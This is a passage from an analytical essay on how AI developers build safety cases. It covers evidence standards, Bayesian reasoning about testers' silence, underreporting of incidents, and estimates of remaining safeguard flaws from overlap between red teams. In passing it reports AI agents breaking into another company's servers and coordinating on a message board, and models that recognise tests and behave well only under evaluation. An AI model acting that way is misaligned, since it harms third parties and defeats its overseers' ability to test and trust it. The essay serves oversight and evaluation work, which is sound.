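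The two arguments cover different failures at OpenAI. By 17 July the company knew that Hugging Face had a log of the intrusion, so Ballantyne's argument applies to anything OpenAI then believed about its own agents. The leaders who had handled the server problem on 5 July did not know about the message board and may have had no reason to suspect it existed. Only Goldberg's argument applies to them, because other people relied on them to know what their own staff had seen.

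Readers of a safety case do not need to settle the dispute over justification. They will bear some of the risk, so they have an interest both in how well the developer investigated and in whether its conclusion fits what it found.

### Three standards for a safety case

A safety case could aim to account for all the evidence the developer holds, all the evidence it could obtain with reasonable effort, or all the evidence that exists. Suppose a bank uses a model to run some of its software and hires a red team to attack the model. In March the team finds a reliable way to make the model help with a cyberattack despite its safeguards. In May the developer publishes a safety case claiming that the safeguards withstand skilled attackers, but the people who worked on the case hadn't seen the red team's result. Which of these standards the case meets depends partly on why they hadn't seen it.

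| Why the result never reached the authors | All evidence held | All obtainable with reasonable effort | All that exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| The red team emailed it to an address that nobody at the developer reads | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| The bank would have shared it, but the developer never asked its customers for such results | Met | Not met | Not met |
| The developer asked, and the bank refused | Met only if the case mentions the refusal | Met only if the case mentions the refusal | Not met |
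| The bank kept the test secret, and an ordinary inquiry would not have revealed it | Met | Met | Not met |

Evidence held should include records that nobody has read, because otherwise a company could meet the standard by not reading what it receives. Even with unread records included, this standard is the easiest of the three to check, because an auditor needs only the developer's files. It is also harder to meet than it sounds. Anthropic's February 2026 report did not meet it, because the company had the transcript of the January break-in in its records but nobody had read it. Under Anthropic's current policy, reports should include other evidence that the company "considered", which is narrower still. The standard's main weakness is that it rewards a developer for not asking for evidence. In the second row of the table, the developer gets a better verdict than if it had emailed its customers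 once and ignored their replies.

Requiring all obtainable evidence removes that reward, but somebody then has to decide how much effort is reasonable. Good's theorem suggests that effort is reasonable as long as the expected improvement in the decision outweighs it. The improvement has to include harm avoided to people outside the company, since the developer itself may benefit from not knowing. By that test, searching the transcripts for Hugging Face's domain name on 16 July was plainly reasonable. So is asking large customers whether their red teams have broken the safeguards. Sending investigators to every small business that uses the model probably isn't reasonable.

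No developer can know that it has accounted for all the existing evidence, so it would be unfair to judge an author's conduct by that standard. But it is the right standard for judging whether the conclusion can stand. In the last row of the table, the authors have done nothing wrong, yet the safeguards are broken. They are much like Harman's newspaper reader, except that her belief was true. An inquiry after an accident should ask both what the developer could have found out and what anybody knew.

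The obtainable standard is the most suitable for deciding whether a safety case is good enough to rely on. The authors should also say which standard they claim to have met, because readers can't tell from the phrase "all relevant evidence" alone.

### The indefeasibility criterion

Engineers have approached the same difficulty by looking at doubts. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes a stricter way of writing assurance cases, which include safety cases. Its test of success, called indefeasibility, comes from the theory of knowledge. A case's authors must have dealt with every doubt they have identified, and must be sure that no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. They may leave some doubts standing if they have examined and consciously accepted them. A case fails if there may be doubts its authors do not know about, or if they know of a doubt and have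 not addressed it.

The authors therefore have to search for defeaters and answer each one, by showing that it is mistaken or by changing the system or the case. Philosophers call a defeater rebutting if it is evidence that a claim is false, as the bank's red-team result is, and undercutting if it weakens the link between a claim and its evidence. If the developer's own testers were much less skilled than the bank's, that would undercut their clean result without showing that the safeguards fail. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest writing a countercase, a full argument that the system is unsafe.

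Unlike the three standards, the criterion does not depend on having or finding any particular piece of evidence. The authors of the May safety case cannot cite the bank's result, but they can write down the possibility that somebody outside has already broken the safeguards and has not told them. They then need an answer to it, and the obvious one is that nobody has reported any such thing. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend weighing evidence by how well it discriminates between a claim and its negation. Let *p* be the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and *q* the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. One measure they describe is then

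$$\frac{p - q}{p + q}$$

The claim might be that no outsider has broken the safeguards, and the evidence might be that no one has reported doing so. If a successful tester would almost certainly have told the developer, the lack of a report is much more likely when the claim is true than when it is false, and the measure is close to 1. If confidentiality agreements would have kept the tester quiet, the lack of a report is about equally likely either way, so the measure is close to zero and the evidence barely supports the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer rough judgements to exact figures here, and a rough judgement would be enough to tell which situation the developer is in.

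Read literally, the condition about unknown doubts would require a case to account for all the evidence that exists, which no case could do. More practically, Bloomfield and Rushby ask authors to search comprehensively and to document both the search and the answers. This is close to the obtainable standard, with an added duty to record doubts that the search could not settle. Authors might satisfy them by naming the possibility of an unreported break, recording the bank's refusal to share and explaining why the remaining risk was acceptable, but their case would still be wrong.

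How well such a search works depends on where the authors look. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, observe that complex systems often fail because their designers drew the system's boundary too narrowly and overlooked the organisations and people around it. They cite an analysis of an AI-driven system for monitoring prescriptions, which used a method that covers this wider setting and found previously unrecognised hazards. Authors who treat the model alone as the system will not think of a bank's red team as a source of doubts.

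A single outside finding can weaken a safety argument more when the argument rests mainly on the developer not having found problems. Feakins and colleagues complain that developers present models as safe because they could not find problems at deployment. An aircraft engine maker, by contrast, can point to design decisions that make failure unlikely, and tests the engine as one step among many.

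### When to stop searching

A sceptic can object that no safety case can prove its own completeness. A developer that claims to have considered all the relevant evidence needs evidence for that claim, then a reason to think that this further evidence is complete, and so on without end. The most important doubts may also be ones that nobody has thought of.

The objection is correct about proof, but Bloomfield and Rushby do not ask for certainty. They want each step of the argument to be deductive, so that the conclusion follows if the premises are true, but the premises need only be reasonable or plausible. When an argument runs through a list of hazards, the claim that the list is complete becomes another premise, which the safety case writer has to support with evidence such as a hazard analysis. If the writer has no support yet, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest inserting an explicit claim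 that something is missing, so that the gap stays visible. Hempel notes that a deductive argument automatically satisfies the total evidence requirement, because no further evidence can weaken the link between premises and conclusion. But further evidence can still show that a premise is false, and the premise that nothing is missing is an obvious candidate, so a deductive structure does not excuse the writer from the requirement.

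Evidence about whether a search was complete can come from outside that search. For example, METR's random sample of message-board posts revealed the gaps in OpenAI's first selection of transcripts before METR had seen the missing transcripts.

A safety case can also justify the decision to stop looking, which is a more modest claim than completeness. In Good's terms, a further inquiry is worth making if

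$$V_{\text{look}} - V_{\text{now}} > \text{cost of looking}$$

where the values again include harm to outsiders. The authors can stop when no inquiry still open to them passes this test. They may be able to argue that no plausible answer would change the decision, in which case the left side is zero. Or they may argue that the answer could change it but is too unlikely, or too expensive to get. Either way they have to say whom they asked, who refused, and what sort of finding would have led them to decide differently. A reader can then dispute the particular judgement, for instance by pointing out that a refusal from a large customer deserved a second request. How to put figures on the left side is a separate problem, and a hard one.

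The rule can fail if the authors judge each source separately. Neither Hugging Face's log nor the credentials OpenAI found could on its own explain the July intrusion, and an author assessing either one in isolation could reasonably have judged it not worth pursuing.

The developer also calculates with its own probabilities, which it formed from the same incomplete evidence. If it has never imagined that its test agents could attack another company, it will put the chance of learning this from outsiders at about zero and stop searching at once. A decision to stop is therefore only as good as the information behind it, and the developer should reopen the search when that information changes. Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July gave OpenAI new information of this kind.

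## Estimating how far unseen evidence could change the conclusion

A developer deciding whether to pursue somebody else's findings needs a rough estimate of how far they could change its conclusion, and it can make that estimate before seeing them. The calculation depends on what the developer already knows: that an outsider tested the model, that no tester has complained, that no user has reported harm, or that two red teams found some of the same flaws. The worked examples below use invented inputs except where they name a source.

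Real inputs would be uncertain too. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to put probabilities on a small, seven-component part of the cyberattack template by Goemans and colleagues. To be 95% confident in that part, they needed to be about 99.3% confident in each component. They found credible figures hard to obtain, though trying to obtain them can improve a safety case. A developer will probably learn more by varying the inputs and seeing how the result changes than by relying on any single result.

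### A test whose result the developer has not seen

Suppose a developer starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that its model is unsafe, meaning that a skilled attacker could get round the safeguards within a week. If the model is unsafe, the developer's own tests still have a 40% chance of coming back clean. If it is safe, they have a 95% chance. The tests come back clean, and by Bayes' rule the chance that the model is unsafe falls to

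$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.40}{0.10 \times 0.40 + 0.90 \times 0.95} \approx 4.5\%$$

The developer releases models only when this figure is below 5%, so it can go ahead. It then learns that a government institute has also tested the model, but not what the institute found. An unsafe model has a 60% chance of failing the institute's test, and a safe one has a 5% chance.

The arithmetic is easiest in odds, the chance that the model is unsafe (*U*) divided by the chance that it is safe (*S*). For any new result *E*,

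$$\frac{P(U \mid E)}{P(S \mid E)} = \frac{P(U)}{P(S)} \times \frac{P(E \mid U)}{P(E \mid S)}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. For a failed test it is 0.60/0.05, or 12, which raises the chance that the model is unsafe from 4.5% to about 36%. For a passed test it is 0.40/0.95, or 0.42, which lowers the chance to about 1.9%.

The developer should expect a pass, since the chance of a failure is only about 7.5%, but a failure would reverse the decision to release. Much weaker evidence would also reverse it, because 4.5% is so close to the limit that any result with a likelihood ratio above 1.125 would push it over. If the limit were 40% or 1%, the developer would have no reason to ask for the institute's result, because it would release the model regardless at 40% and hold it back regardless at 1%.

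Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows that a release limit implies a judgement about costs. A developer with a 5% limit is treating the release of an unsafe model as 19 times as bad as holding back a safe one. Suppose that releasing a safe model is worth 1, releasing an unsafe one costs 19 and not releasing is worth 0. With the 4.5% taken more exactly as 4.47%, the expected value of releasing now is

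$$0.9553 \times 1 - 0.0447 \times 19 \approx 0.11$$

If the developer gets the institute's result first and releases only after a pass, the expected value is about 0.57. The difference of 0.46 is the value of the result, which is the left side of the stopping rule that follows from Good's theorem. By that rule, the developer should wait for the institute unless the loss from waiting exceeds about half the benefit of releasing a safe model.

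All this depends on the 60% and the 5%. Developers often report how frequently a test catches bad behaviour, but Kaur points out that this figure means little without the false alarm rate. If 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones would fail a test, failing it has a likelihood ratio of only 1.06. Testers can estimate the detection rate with a positive control, a model they know to be unsafe. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their tests catch them. The false alarm rate is harder to estimate because it requires a model that really is acceptable.

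Kaur also works through a much weaker test, which uses 520 prompts to distinguish a model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts from one that does so once in 2,000. The likelihood ratio is 0.77 for no harmful answers and 1.54 for exactly one. If those were the rates for an unsafe and a safe model, a single harmful answer would still raise the developer's estimate from 4.5% to 6.7%, which is over the limit.

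The assumption most likely to be wrong is that the two tests' misses are independent. If the institute uses much the same prompts as the developer, an unsafe model that passes one test will probably pass the other. Suppose the institute has only a 20% chance of catching an unsafe model that the developer has missed. Failing the institute's test would then raise the chance that the model is unsafe to 16%, which still reverses the decision, but passing would lower it only to 3.8%. Overlapping methods therefore remove most of the reassurance that a pass would otherwise give.

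Engineers who combine several safety mechanisms in one machine face the same problem. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, advise them not to assume that the mechanisms fail independently, and to estimate the correlation from experiments where they can. AI testers have an extra reason for caution, because a model that recognises a test may adopt one way of behaving for all tests. Kaur argues that this would cap how much any number of tests could reveal together.

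### Silence from testers

More often the developer hears nothing. Suppose that the institute never mentions a clean result and passes on an adverse one with probability *r*. Silence then has probability 1 − 0.60*r* if the model is unsafe and 1 − 0.05*r* if it is safe. Starting from the 4.5%, the chance that the model is unsafe after silence is

$$\frac{0.0447\,(1 - 0.60r)}{0.0447\,(1 - 0.60r) + 0.9553\,(1 - 0.05r)}$$

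If *r* is 1, hearing nothing is as informative as a clean result, and the estimated risk is 1.9%. If *r* is 0.3, the estimate is about 3.75%. In the second case, a developer that assumes it would have heard bad news will think the risk has fallen by more than half, when it has fallen by about a sixth.

*r* can be low even if nobody hides anything. The tester has to be free to share the result, decide to share it, find somebody to send it to and get that person to read it. If each of these four steps has a 75% chance of success, *r* is about 0.32.

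The weakest assumption here is that testers keep quiet about clean results. A deployer that sells a product built on the model, or a testing firm that hopes for more work from the developer, has reason to publicise them. Suppose such a tester passes on 80% of clean results and 30% of adverse ones. Silence then has a probability of 0.50 if the model is unsafe and 0.225 if it is safe, so it raises the chance that the model is unsafe, to 9.4%. This puts the release over the limit, even though the developer still hears nothing and the tester is as likely as before to pass on an adverse result.

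Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, took this reasoning to its limit by studying sellers who know how good their product is and can prove it. The seller with the best product will prove it, because otherwise buyers would assume it is average. Buyers then know that any silent seller has something less than the best, so the seller with the next-best product proves its quality too. This continues until only the seller of the worst product has no reason to disclose, and buyers can take silence to mean the product is the worst. Economists call this unraveling. In the running example, if the tester always announced a clean result, silence could only mean an adverse one, and the developer should go straight to 36%.

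In practice, people often withhold bad news without being found out. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, sought to explain why company managers withhold information whose release would not harm the business. One explanation is that outsiders do not know whether the manager has any information. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) explains that in this and later models, unraveling stops because a person with bad news can pretend to have no news, and nobody can prove that they have no evidence.

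Suppose an outside party would announce any clean result and conceal any adverse one, but the developer does not know whether that party has tested the model. If the chance of a test is 50%, silence raises the chance that the model is unsafe to 6.7%. If the chance of a test is 10%, silence raises it only to 4.7%, hardly different from the developer's starting estimate. The release exceeds the limit once the chance of a test passes about 19%.

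| What the developer believes about the outside party | Chance that the model is unsafe after silence |
|---|---|
| It tested the model, and passes on every adverse result but no clean ones | 1.9% |
| It tested the model, and passes on 30% of adverse results but no clean ones | 3.75% |
| It tested the model, and passes on 30% of adverse results and 80% of clean ones | 9.4% |
| It tested the model, and passes on every clean result but no adverse ones | 36% |
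| There is a 50% chance that it tested the model, and it passes on only clean results | 6.7% |
| There is a 10% chance that it tested the model, and it passes on only clean results | 4.7% |

Unraveling has other conditions, and outside testers often don't meet them. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) notes that Grossman and Milgrom assume whoever holds the evidence always wants to push beliefs in one direction. A bank whose red team has broken a model may not care what others believe about it, and would then have no reason to announce good news or bad. Unraveling can also fail because disclosure has a cost, but *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that this happens only if the cost outweighs the benefit of disclosing. A penalty for breaching a confidentiality agreement could easily be that large.

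The conditions fit the developer much better. It wants its model to look safe, and readers often know from its published safety framework which tests it should have run. If a risk report omits one of those results without explanation, readers have good reason to assume that the result was bad. Silence from a bank they have never heard of doesn't support the same assumption. A developer that wants to draw conclusions from outsiders' silence therefore has to find out who has tested the model and make sure those testers are free to report what they found.

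### No reports from users

After release, a developer may point out that people have used the model a million times and nobody has reported a certain kind of harm. If every such event would have been reported, this record puts an upper limit on the rate. Let *p* be the chance of the event in one use. The chance of seeing none in *n* uses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this falls to 5%. For large *n*, this limit is close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Kaur applies it to tests, where no harmful answers in 520 prompts means a limit of about 0.57%.

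Users do not report everything. Let *s* be the reporting share, the fraction of events that somebody notices, traces to the model and reports to the developer. The chance that one use produces a *reported* event is then *ps*, and the limit becomes

$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n \times s}$$

If a million uses produce no report, the limit is 3 events per million uses when *s* is 100% and 50 per million when *s* is 6%. The second limit is the same as for 60,000 closely watched uses with no event. A share that low can easily arise. For example, if people notice 40% of events, trace 40% of those to the model and report 40% of what they trace, the developer hears of 6.4%.

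The 6% figure comes from medicine. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that estimated how many side effects never reached the official reporting systems. The studies compared the reactions researchers found through intensive monitoring with those that had been reported. The median share that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. For particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was 85%.

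| Reporting share | Where it comes from | 95% upper limit after a million uses with no reports |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | The assumption that people report everything | 3 per million |
| 18% | Upper end of the middle half of Hazell and Shakir's studies | 17 per million |
| 15% | Median for particular serious reactions | 20 per million |
| 6% | Median of all the studies | 50 per million |
| 2% | Lower end of the middle half | 150 per million |

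Even within medicine, no single reporting rate applies to every kind of drug reaction. *Comparison of hospital episodes with ‘drug‐induced’ disorders* (Barrow, Waller and Wise, 2006) compared British doctors' reports with hospital records for 20 kinds of reaction. The ratio of reports to hospital cases ranged from 0% to 130%, and a ratio above 100% suggests that the hospital records were incomplete too. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which doctors reported 4% of 674 cases of a life-threatening skin reaction, and a study at one Australian centre in which they reported 71.6% of 81 cases of severe skin reactions.

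Hazell and Shakir found mixed evidence that people report serious adverse drug reactions more often than others. In five general practice studies, under-reporting was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. But in five of the eight hospital studies, under-reporting of serious reactions was still 95%.

The share for AI could be lower than in medicine. A doctor has training, a national system to report to and a list of the drugs the patient takes. The owner of a server that an AI agent has broken into may never learn that a model was involved. But an AI developer can search transcripts of the use it hosts, while a drug company cannot watch what its product does inside each patient. If the developer searches them, the share for hosted use could be far higher than 6%. When customers run a model on their own machines, the developer has no transcripts to search, and the share may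 be close to zero.

A developer could estimate the share of incidents reported to it as Hazell and Shakir's studies did, by searching a sample of records thoroughly and checking how many of the events it found had already been reported. For example, Anthropic's 2026 search of its own transcripts found four serious incidents, apparently without a report from any victim. If those four are a fair sample of such incidents, the reporting share could still be as high as 53%, since at that level there would be a 5% chance that none of the four was reported. Four incidents therefore show little more than that the share was probably not close to 100%.

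Public databases of AI incidents don't provide the figure either. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) observes that these databases rely on media coverage, so they miss unreported incidents and overrepresent those involving large, English-speaking companies. The databases also differ in what they count as an incident. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) found 1,460 incidents in one leading database and 9,218 in another.

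The most damaging assumption to get wrong is that the same share of every kind of event gets reported. Users are far more likely to complain about a rude answer than about a quiet theft of data. If nobody ever notices a certain kind of event, its share is zero, and any number of uses without a report sets no limit on how often it happens. The developer should therefore do the calculation separately for each kind of harm it claims to have ruled out.

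The formula also treats each use as an independent trial. If a thousand customers each repeat one task a thousand times, the developer learns much less than from a million different tasks. Kaur describes a standard correction for tests, which a developer could use as a rough guide. With groups of 25 similar cases and a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, the effective number of trials falls by a factor of 3.4, and 50 per million becomes about 170.

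### Overlap between two red teams

When two teams have attacked the same model, the developer can estimate how many flaws both missed. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking and releasing the fish they catch, then seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next catch. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) recounts how Eick and colleagues applied the method to software, treating each inspector's list of defects as a catch.

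Suppose Team A finds 40 flaws and Team B finds 30, with 12 on both lists. Team B has found 12 of Team A's 40, or 30%. If it finds 30% of flaws in general, its own 30 flaws imply a total of 100. In symbols,

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_A \times n_B}{m} = \frac{40 \times 30}{12} = 100$$

where *m* is the number of flaws that both teams found. Between them the teams have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different flaws, so about 42 remain. A correction for small numbers, due to Chapman, lowers the total to 97. The usual 95% interval around that runs from about 65 to 129, so even if every assumption holds, the number of flaws left could be anywhere from 7 to about 70.

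The result is also sensitive to *m*. If only six of the twelve matches were really the same flaw, the estimate would double to 200. Matching flaws is difficult with language models because two different prompts may expose one underlying weakness. *To Err is AI* (2024), a study of a public flaw-finding contest at the DEF CON hacking conference, found that the organisers had to distinguish systematic flaws from single failures of the model before they could judge submissions. The two teams would have to agree on such a distinction before comparing lists.

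The assumption most likely to fail is that a flaw's chance of being on Team B's list doesn't depend on whether it is on Team A's. Red teams read the same papers and try the same published attacks, so they tend to find the same flaws. This makes the overlap larger than it would be by chance and the estimate too low. Suppose the model has 200 flaws, and only 40 of them are within easy reach of a collection of attacks that both teams use.

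| | Flaws in the model | Team A finds | Team B finds | Both find, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within reach of the shared attacks | 40 | 24 | 18 | 10.8 |
| Out of reach | 160 | 16 | 12 | 1.2 |
| Total | 200 | 40 | 30 | 12 |

The developer sees only the bottom row, without the 200. It gets the same lists and the same estimate of 100, and concludes that the teams have found 58% of the flaws when they have found 29%. It cannot detect the mistake from the three numbers it has. The flaws most likely to be missing are those that take unusual skill or knowledge to find, which a determined attacker may have.

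Some flaws are much easier to find than others. In its 2026 VulnBench study, the software security company Snyk had language models review the same code five times under identical conditions. Of 161 additional issues the models raised, 22 came up in all five runs and 80 in only one. If every issue had been equally likely to come up in each run, and 22 came up in all five, we would expect only about six to come up just once.

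The estimate will instead be far too high if the developer tells Team B to look where Team A did not, or repairs Team A's flaws before Team B starts, because the lists will hardly overlap. If they don't overlap at all, the formula produces no estimate.

The most careful test of the method on AI concerns agents' actions rather than flaws. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) replayed recorded sessions of AI agents doing office tasks and deliberately interrupted the software that delivered the logs. The test had two activity logs and a third record of a different kind, the state in which the agents left the system. A separate ledger held the true number of actions, so Theodoro could check each estimate.

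With all three records, the 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs, or 269 of 300 if another 23 runs with technical faults count as failures. With only the two activity logs, it contained the true number in 10 of the 277 runs. Those estimates were too low by 54 actions on average, in runs of 316 to 353 actions. The same interruptions had affected both logs, so they recorded mostly the same actions and appeared nearly complete. The intervals were typically only about four actions wide, which would have made the estimates look reliable.

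Theodoro concludes that nobody can detect this kind of failure from the estimate itself, and that an auditor has to examine how each log is produced. For red teams, that means asking, before calculating the estimate, what methods, tools and access each team had. Two teams with the same tools resemble the two activity logs. A developer would get a better estimate by comparing a red team's list with flaws reported by a different kind of source, such as deployers.

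Other uses in AI are further from a safety case. Theodoro mentions one project that estimated the completeness of language models' security audits of web applications, and another that used several models to count errors in labelled data. The second produced valid intervals, but they were too wide to improve on a simple count. *Measuring Brand and Source Discovery under Repeated LLM Queries* (2026) used related methods to estimate how many brands and websites a model would eventually mention if asked the same questions repeatedly. None of these projects estimates the number of ways around a model's safeguards.

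A developer may care less about how many flaws remain than about how often people will run into them. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, propose a simpler calculation that divides the number of flaws that came up exactly once by the total number of times users met a flaw. If users met flaws 200 times and 8 of the flaws came up only once, the chance that the next encounter with a flaw involves one nobody has seen is roughly 4%.

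Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas call this estimate an upper bound, but it holds only on average. In their simulation with 25 encounters, the estimate was below the true value in 47% of trials. The calculation also requires a record of every encounter, but a red team's report normally lists each flaw once, however often the team met it. A rare but catastrophic flaw will barely affect the result, so this figure could support a claim about everyday reliability but not about the worst a determined attacker could do.

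After the Hugging Face intrusion, METR checked OpenAI's transcripts using the same reasoning as the overlap estimate. Because METR drew messages at random from the agents' message board, it did not have to assume that two searches had missed things independently, which is the overlap estimate's main weakness. However, the sample could not include agents that never posted on the board.

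## Obtaining the findings of outside testers

A developer can infer little from a tester's silence unless it knows that the tester examined the model and was free to pass on what it found. The developer can settle both points with testers it hires, because it largely writes the contract. Government institutes and independent researchers work on other terms, and the developer has less control over what it hears from them.

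### What outside tests are for

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a technical report from an association of large AI developers, describes three purposes for an outside test. In confirmation, outsiders check the developer's work, for example by rerunning its tests, examining whether the tests measure the right thing, or reading the whole argument from results to conclusion. In a robustness assessment, they use methods they choose themselves, which can include attacking the model's safeguards as a criminal would. In supplementation, they provide skills the developer lacks, for example by designing a biology test for its staff to use.

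An outsider's purpose limits what they can discover. People doing confirmation can show that a developer has misread its own evidence. The Forum wants them to check whether the developer treats an absence of evidence as evidence of safety, or cites only the results that suit it. But they mostly work from what the developer gives them, so they will probably miss a weakness the developer never looked for. Robustness testers can find such a weakness, although the Forum concedes that their quality varies and that even expert teams miss attacks. Supplementation produces results for the developer's internal use, which may reach nobody else.

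The Forum also suggests giving attackers a list of known weaknesses so that they don't spend time finding them again. This makes sense for a developer that wants to repair as many flaws as possible, but it rules out using the overlap between two teams' findings to estimate how many flaws remain.

### The tester and the model

The developer normally picks the tester, and so decides which kinds of failure anyone will look for. A firm that specialises in biological weapons is unlikely to notice that a model hides its reasoning. The Forum reports that few organisations can do this work well, and expects testers to prove they can protect secrets before getting access. Security is a real concern. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys to public AI models in March, and that in May others probed its servers and tried to reach internal data through an opening METR had left by mistake.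 METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. But a developer can also cite security as a reason to avoid a tester it doesn't want.

Developers and testers have adopted some rules to protect testers' independence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. METR accepts no money from AI companies, though it uses a lot of free access to their models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) states that the company offers to pay all its testers, though some decline, and that payment never depends on the result. These rules deal with money, but a tester that depends on access still has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

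The choice of outside testers has also become political. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some evaluators have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long-standing interest in AI risk. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the digital rights group CDT, warns of the opposite danger, that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". A safety case can help readers judge the selection by naming the testers the developer approached, those it turned down and the risks that nobody examined.

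The next decision is which version of the model to provide. Drawing on interviews by the news site TechCrunch, Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic та OpenAI хочуть впровадити оцінювачів безпеки* that companies have usually brought in outsiders to test a finished model shortly before release. Testers now also want training records and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Models are getting better at recognising tests and may behave well in them, but a tester who compares checkpoints might see when a worrying behaviour first appeared. Alexander Meinke of the testing organisation Apollo Research wants companies to be able to say whether a model ever tried to undermine its own safety training. He says outsiders currently have to trust what companies tell them about this.

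OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), which surveys developers' safety practices, that testers of its o3 model received early checkpoints as well as the final candidates for release. Early access gives testers more time, but the developer keeps training the model. If a tester finds a weakness in an April checkpoint and the developer releases a different one in June, the developer may in good faith consider the finding out of date and drop it. The safety case should include the finding anyway, with evidence that the June model no longer has the weakness. If the tester finds no weakness in April, the developer should also check that this result holds for the June model, but it has less incentive to do so.

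Testers also need to know whether the safeguards are on. They need them off to measure what the model can do, and on to measure whether the safeguards stop an attacker. Many safety cases make claims about both, and OpenAI says that testers of hacking and biological risks have had both versions. When a model with safeguards fails a biology task, testers who have only that version may not be able to tell whether it lacked the knowledge or refused to help. Testers cannot find weaknesses in the safeguards if they have only the version without them.

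### Time limits and the form of the results

In 2025 OpenAI was preparing to release gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone could download and retrain. OpenAI retrained the model to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it, and asked outsiders, including METR, to review its methods. According to METR (2025), OpenAI would consider recommendations only if they concerned ways to bring out or measure dangerous abilities, mattered to catastrophic risk and were feasible within 14 business days with obtainable data. It did not ask METR whether releasing the model was wise. The material OpenAI first supplied included preliminary results and transcripts for another model, o4-mini.

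METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI said it adopted nine, while METR's table lists eight as adopted. METR rated six as urgent and considered five of those done. The exception was a request for the criteria OpenAI would use to rate a model's dangerous abilities as "High". OpenAI answered that it had set thresholds internally for biological and chemical risks, but did not share them.

METR had a good reason to ask, because an earlier model, o3, had already beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology tests. The remaining test, ProtocolQA, might therefore decide the rating. A tester who does not know the thresholds cannot tell which results are close to changing the decision, and so does not know which doubts to pursue.

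The 14-day limit may have been reasonable for a company about to release a model, but a reviewer working under it has no reason to propose a two-month laboratory study. The safety case may then not show that anyone thought the study was necessary. The developer can avoid this by asking testers which questions they would have investigated with more time, and recording those questions as open.

The developer's use of a finding also depends on what the tester hands over.

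| What the tester hands over | What the developer can do | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A verdict | Delay the release or ask for more | Whether the test was sound, and what to repair |
| Scores | Compare them with its own results and thresholds | Whether failures came from refusals, weak tools or faulty scoring |
| Transcripts | See what the model did, and search its own records for similar behaviour | How hard the tester tried, and how often the behaviour occurs |
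| Transcripts and methods | Repeat the test, and estimate how often it catches an unsafe model | Whether later models pass only because they have trained on this test |

A developer that receives only a tester's verdict cannot work out how much a failed test should raise its risk estimate, because it does not know the test's detection and false alarm rates.

OpenAI also offers some testers "zero-data retention", which means that it does not keep their prompts or the model's answers. This protects the testers' methods, but a developer that keeps no transcripts cannot search them for findings that the tester failed to report. Anthropic found its four break-ins by searching old transcripts.

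### Publication, and results that arrive late

OpenAI's 2025 post quotes from its contracts with testers. One excerpt lets a tester publish only after OpenAI has reviewed the text and approved it in writing. The confidential material includes the outputs of unreleased models, anything the tester produced with them, and the terms of the agreement. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and points to reports that testers published after such reviews.

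These terms let a finding reach OpenAI but can keep it from a bank that uses the model, a rival whose model has the same weakness, or a reader who wants to check whether OpenAI's safety case mentions it. If nobody outside the company can check, the developer risks little by leaving the finding out.

Another excerpt is less restrictive. It ends confidentiality for most information after two years and lets researchers publish noncommercial work on the publicly released version without approval. Under those terms, a tester who breaks an unreleased model may have to wait for the release and break the model again before publishing the result.

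METR's review of gpt-oss-120b is an example of the approval process. OpenAI asked METR to remove a comparison of OpenAI's published paper with an earlier draft, because OpenAI treats drafts as confidential. METR says its conclusions did not change, but the passage was about how OpenAI had responded to the request for its danger criteria, the only urgent recommendation that OpenAI had not fully met.

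OpenAI's September 2026 principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay is easy to justify when the finding is a working attack, but a contract should still set a deadline, since a developer could otherwise postpone publication by never finishing the repair.

Testing continues after the release. The Forum acknowledges that people may discover the most dangerous attacks only then, when many different adversaries try the model. By then the tester's contract may have expired, and the tester may no longer have a contact who expects to hear from it. METR persisted after OpenAI published its gpt-oss paper, and only then learned that the internal thresholds existed.

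A finding can also arrive too late to be included in the document it belongs in. With Anthropic's risk reports, a finding that arrives just after the coverage date could go unmentioned for about seven months. To prevent this, a contract can require testers to report later findings for as long as the model is in use. It can also name the person who will receive them and state which findings would reopen the safety case.

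### METR's pilot with four companies

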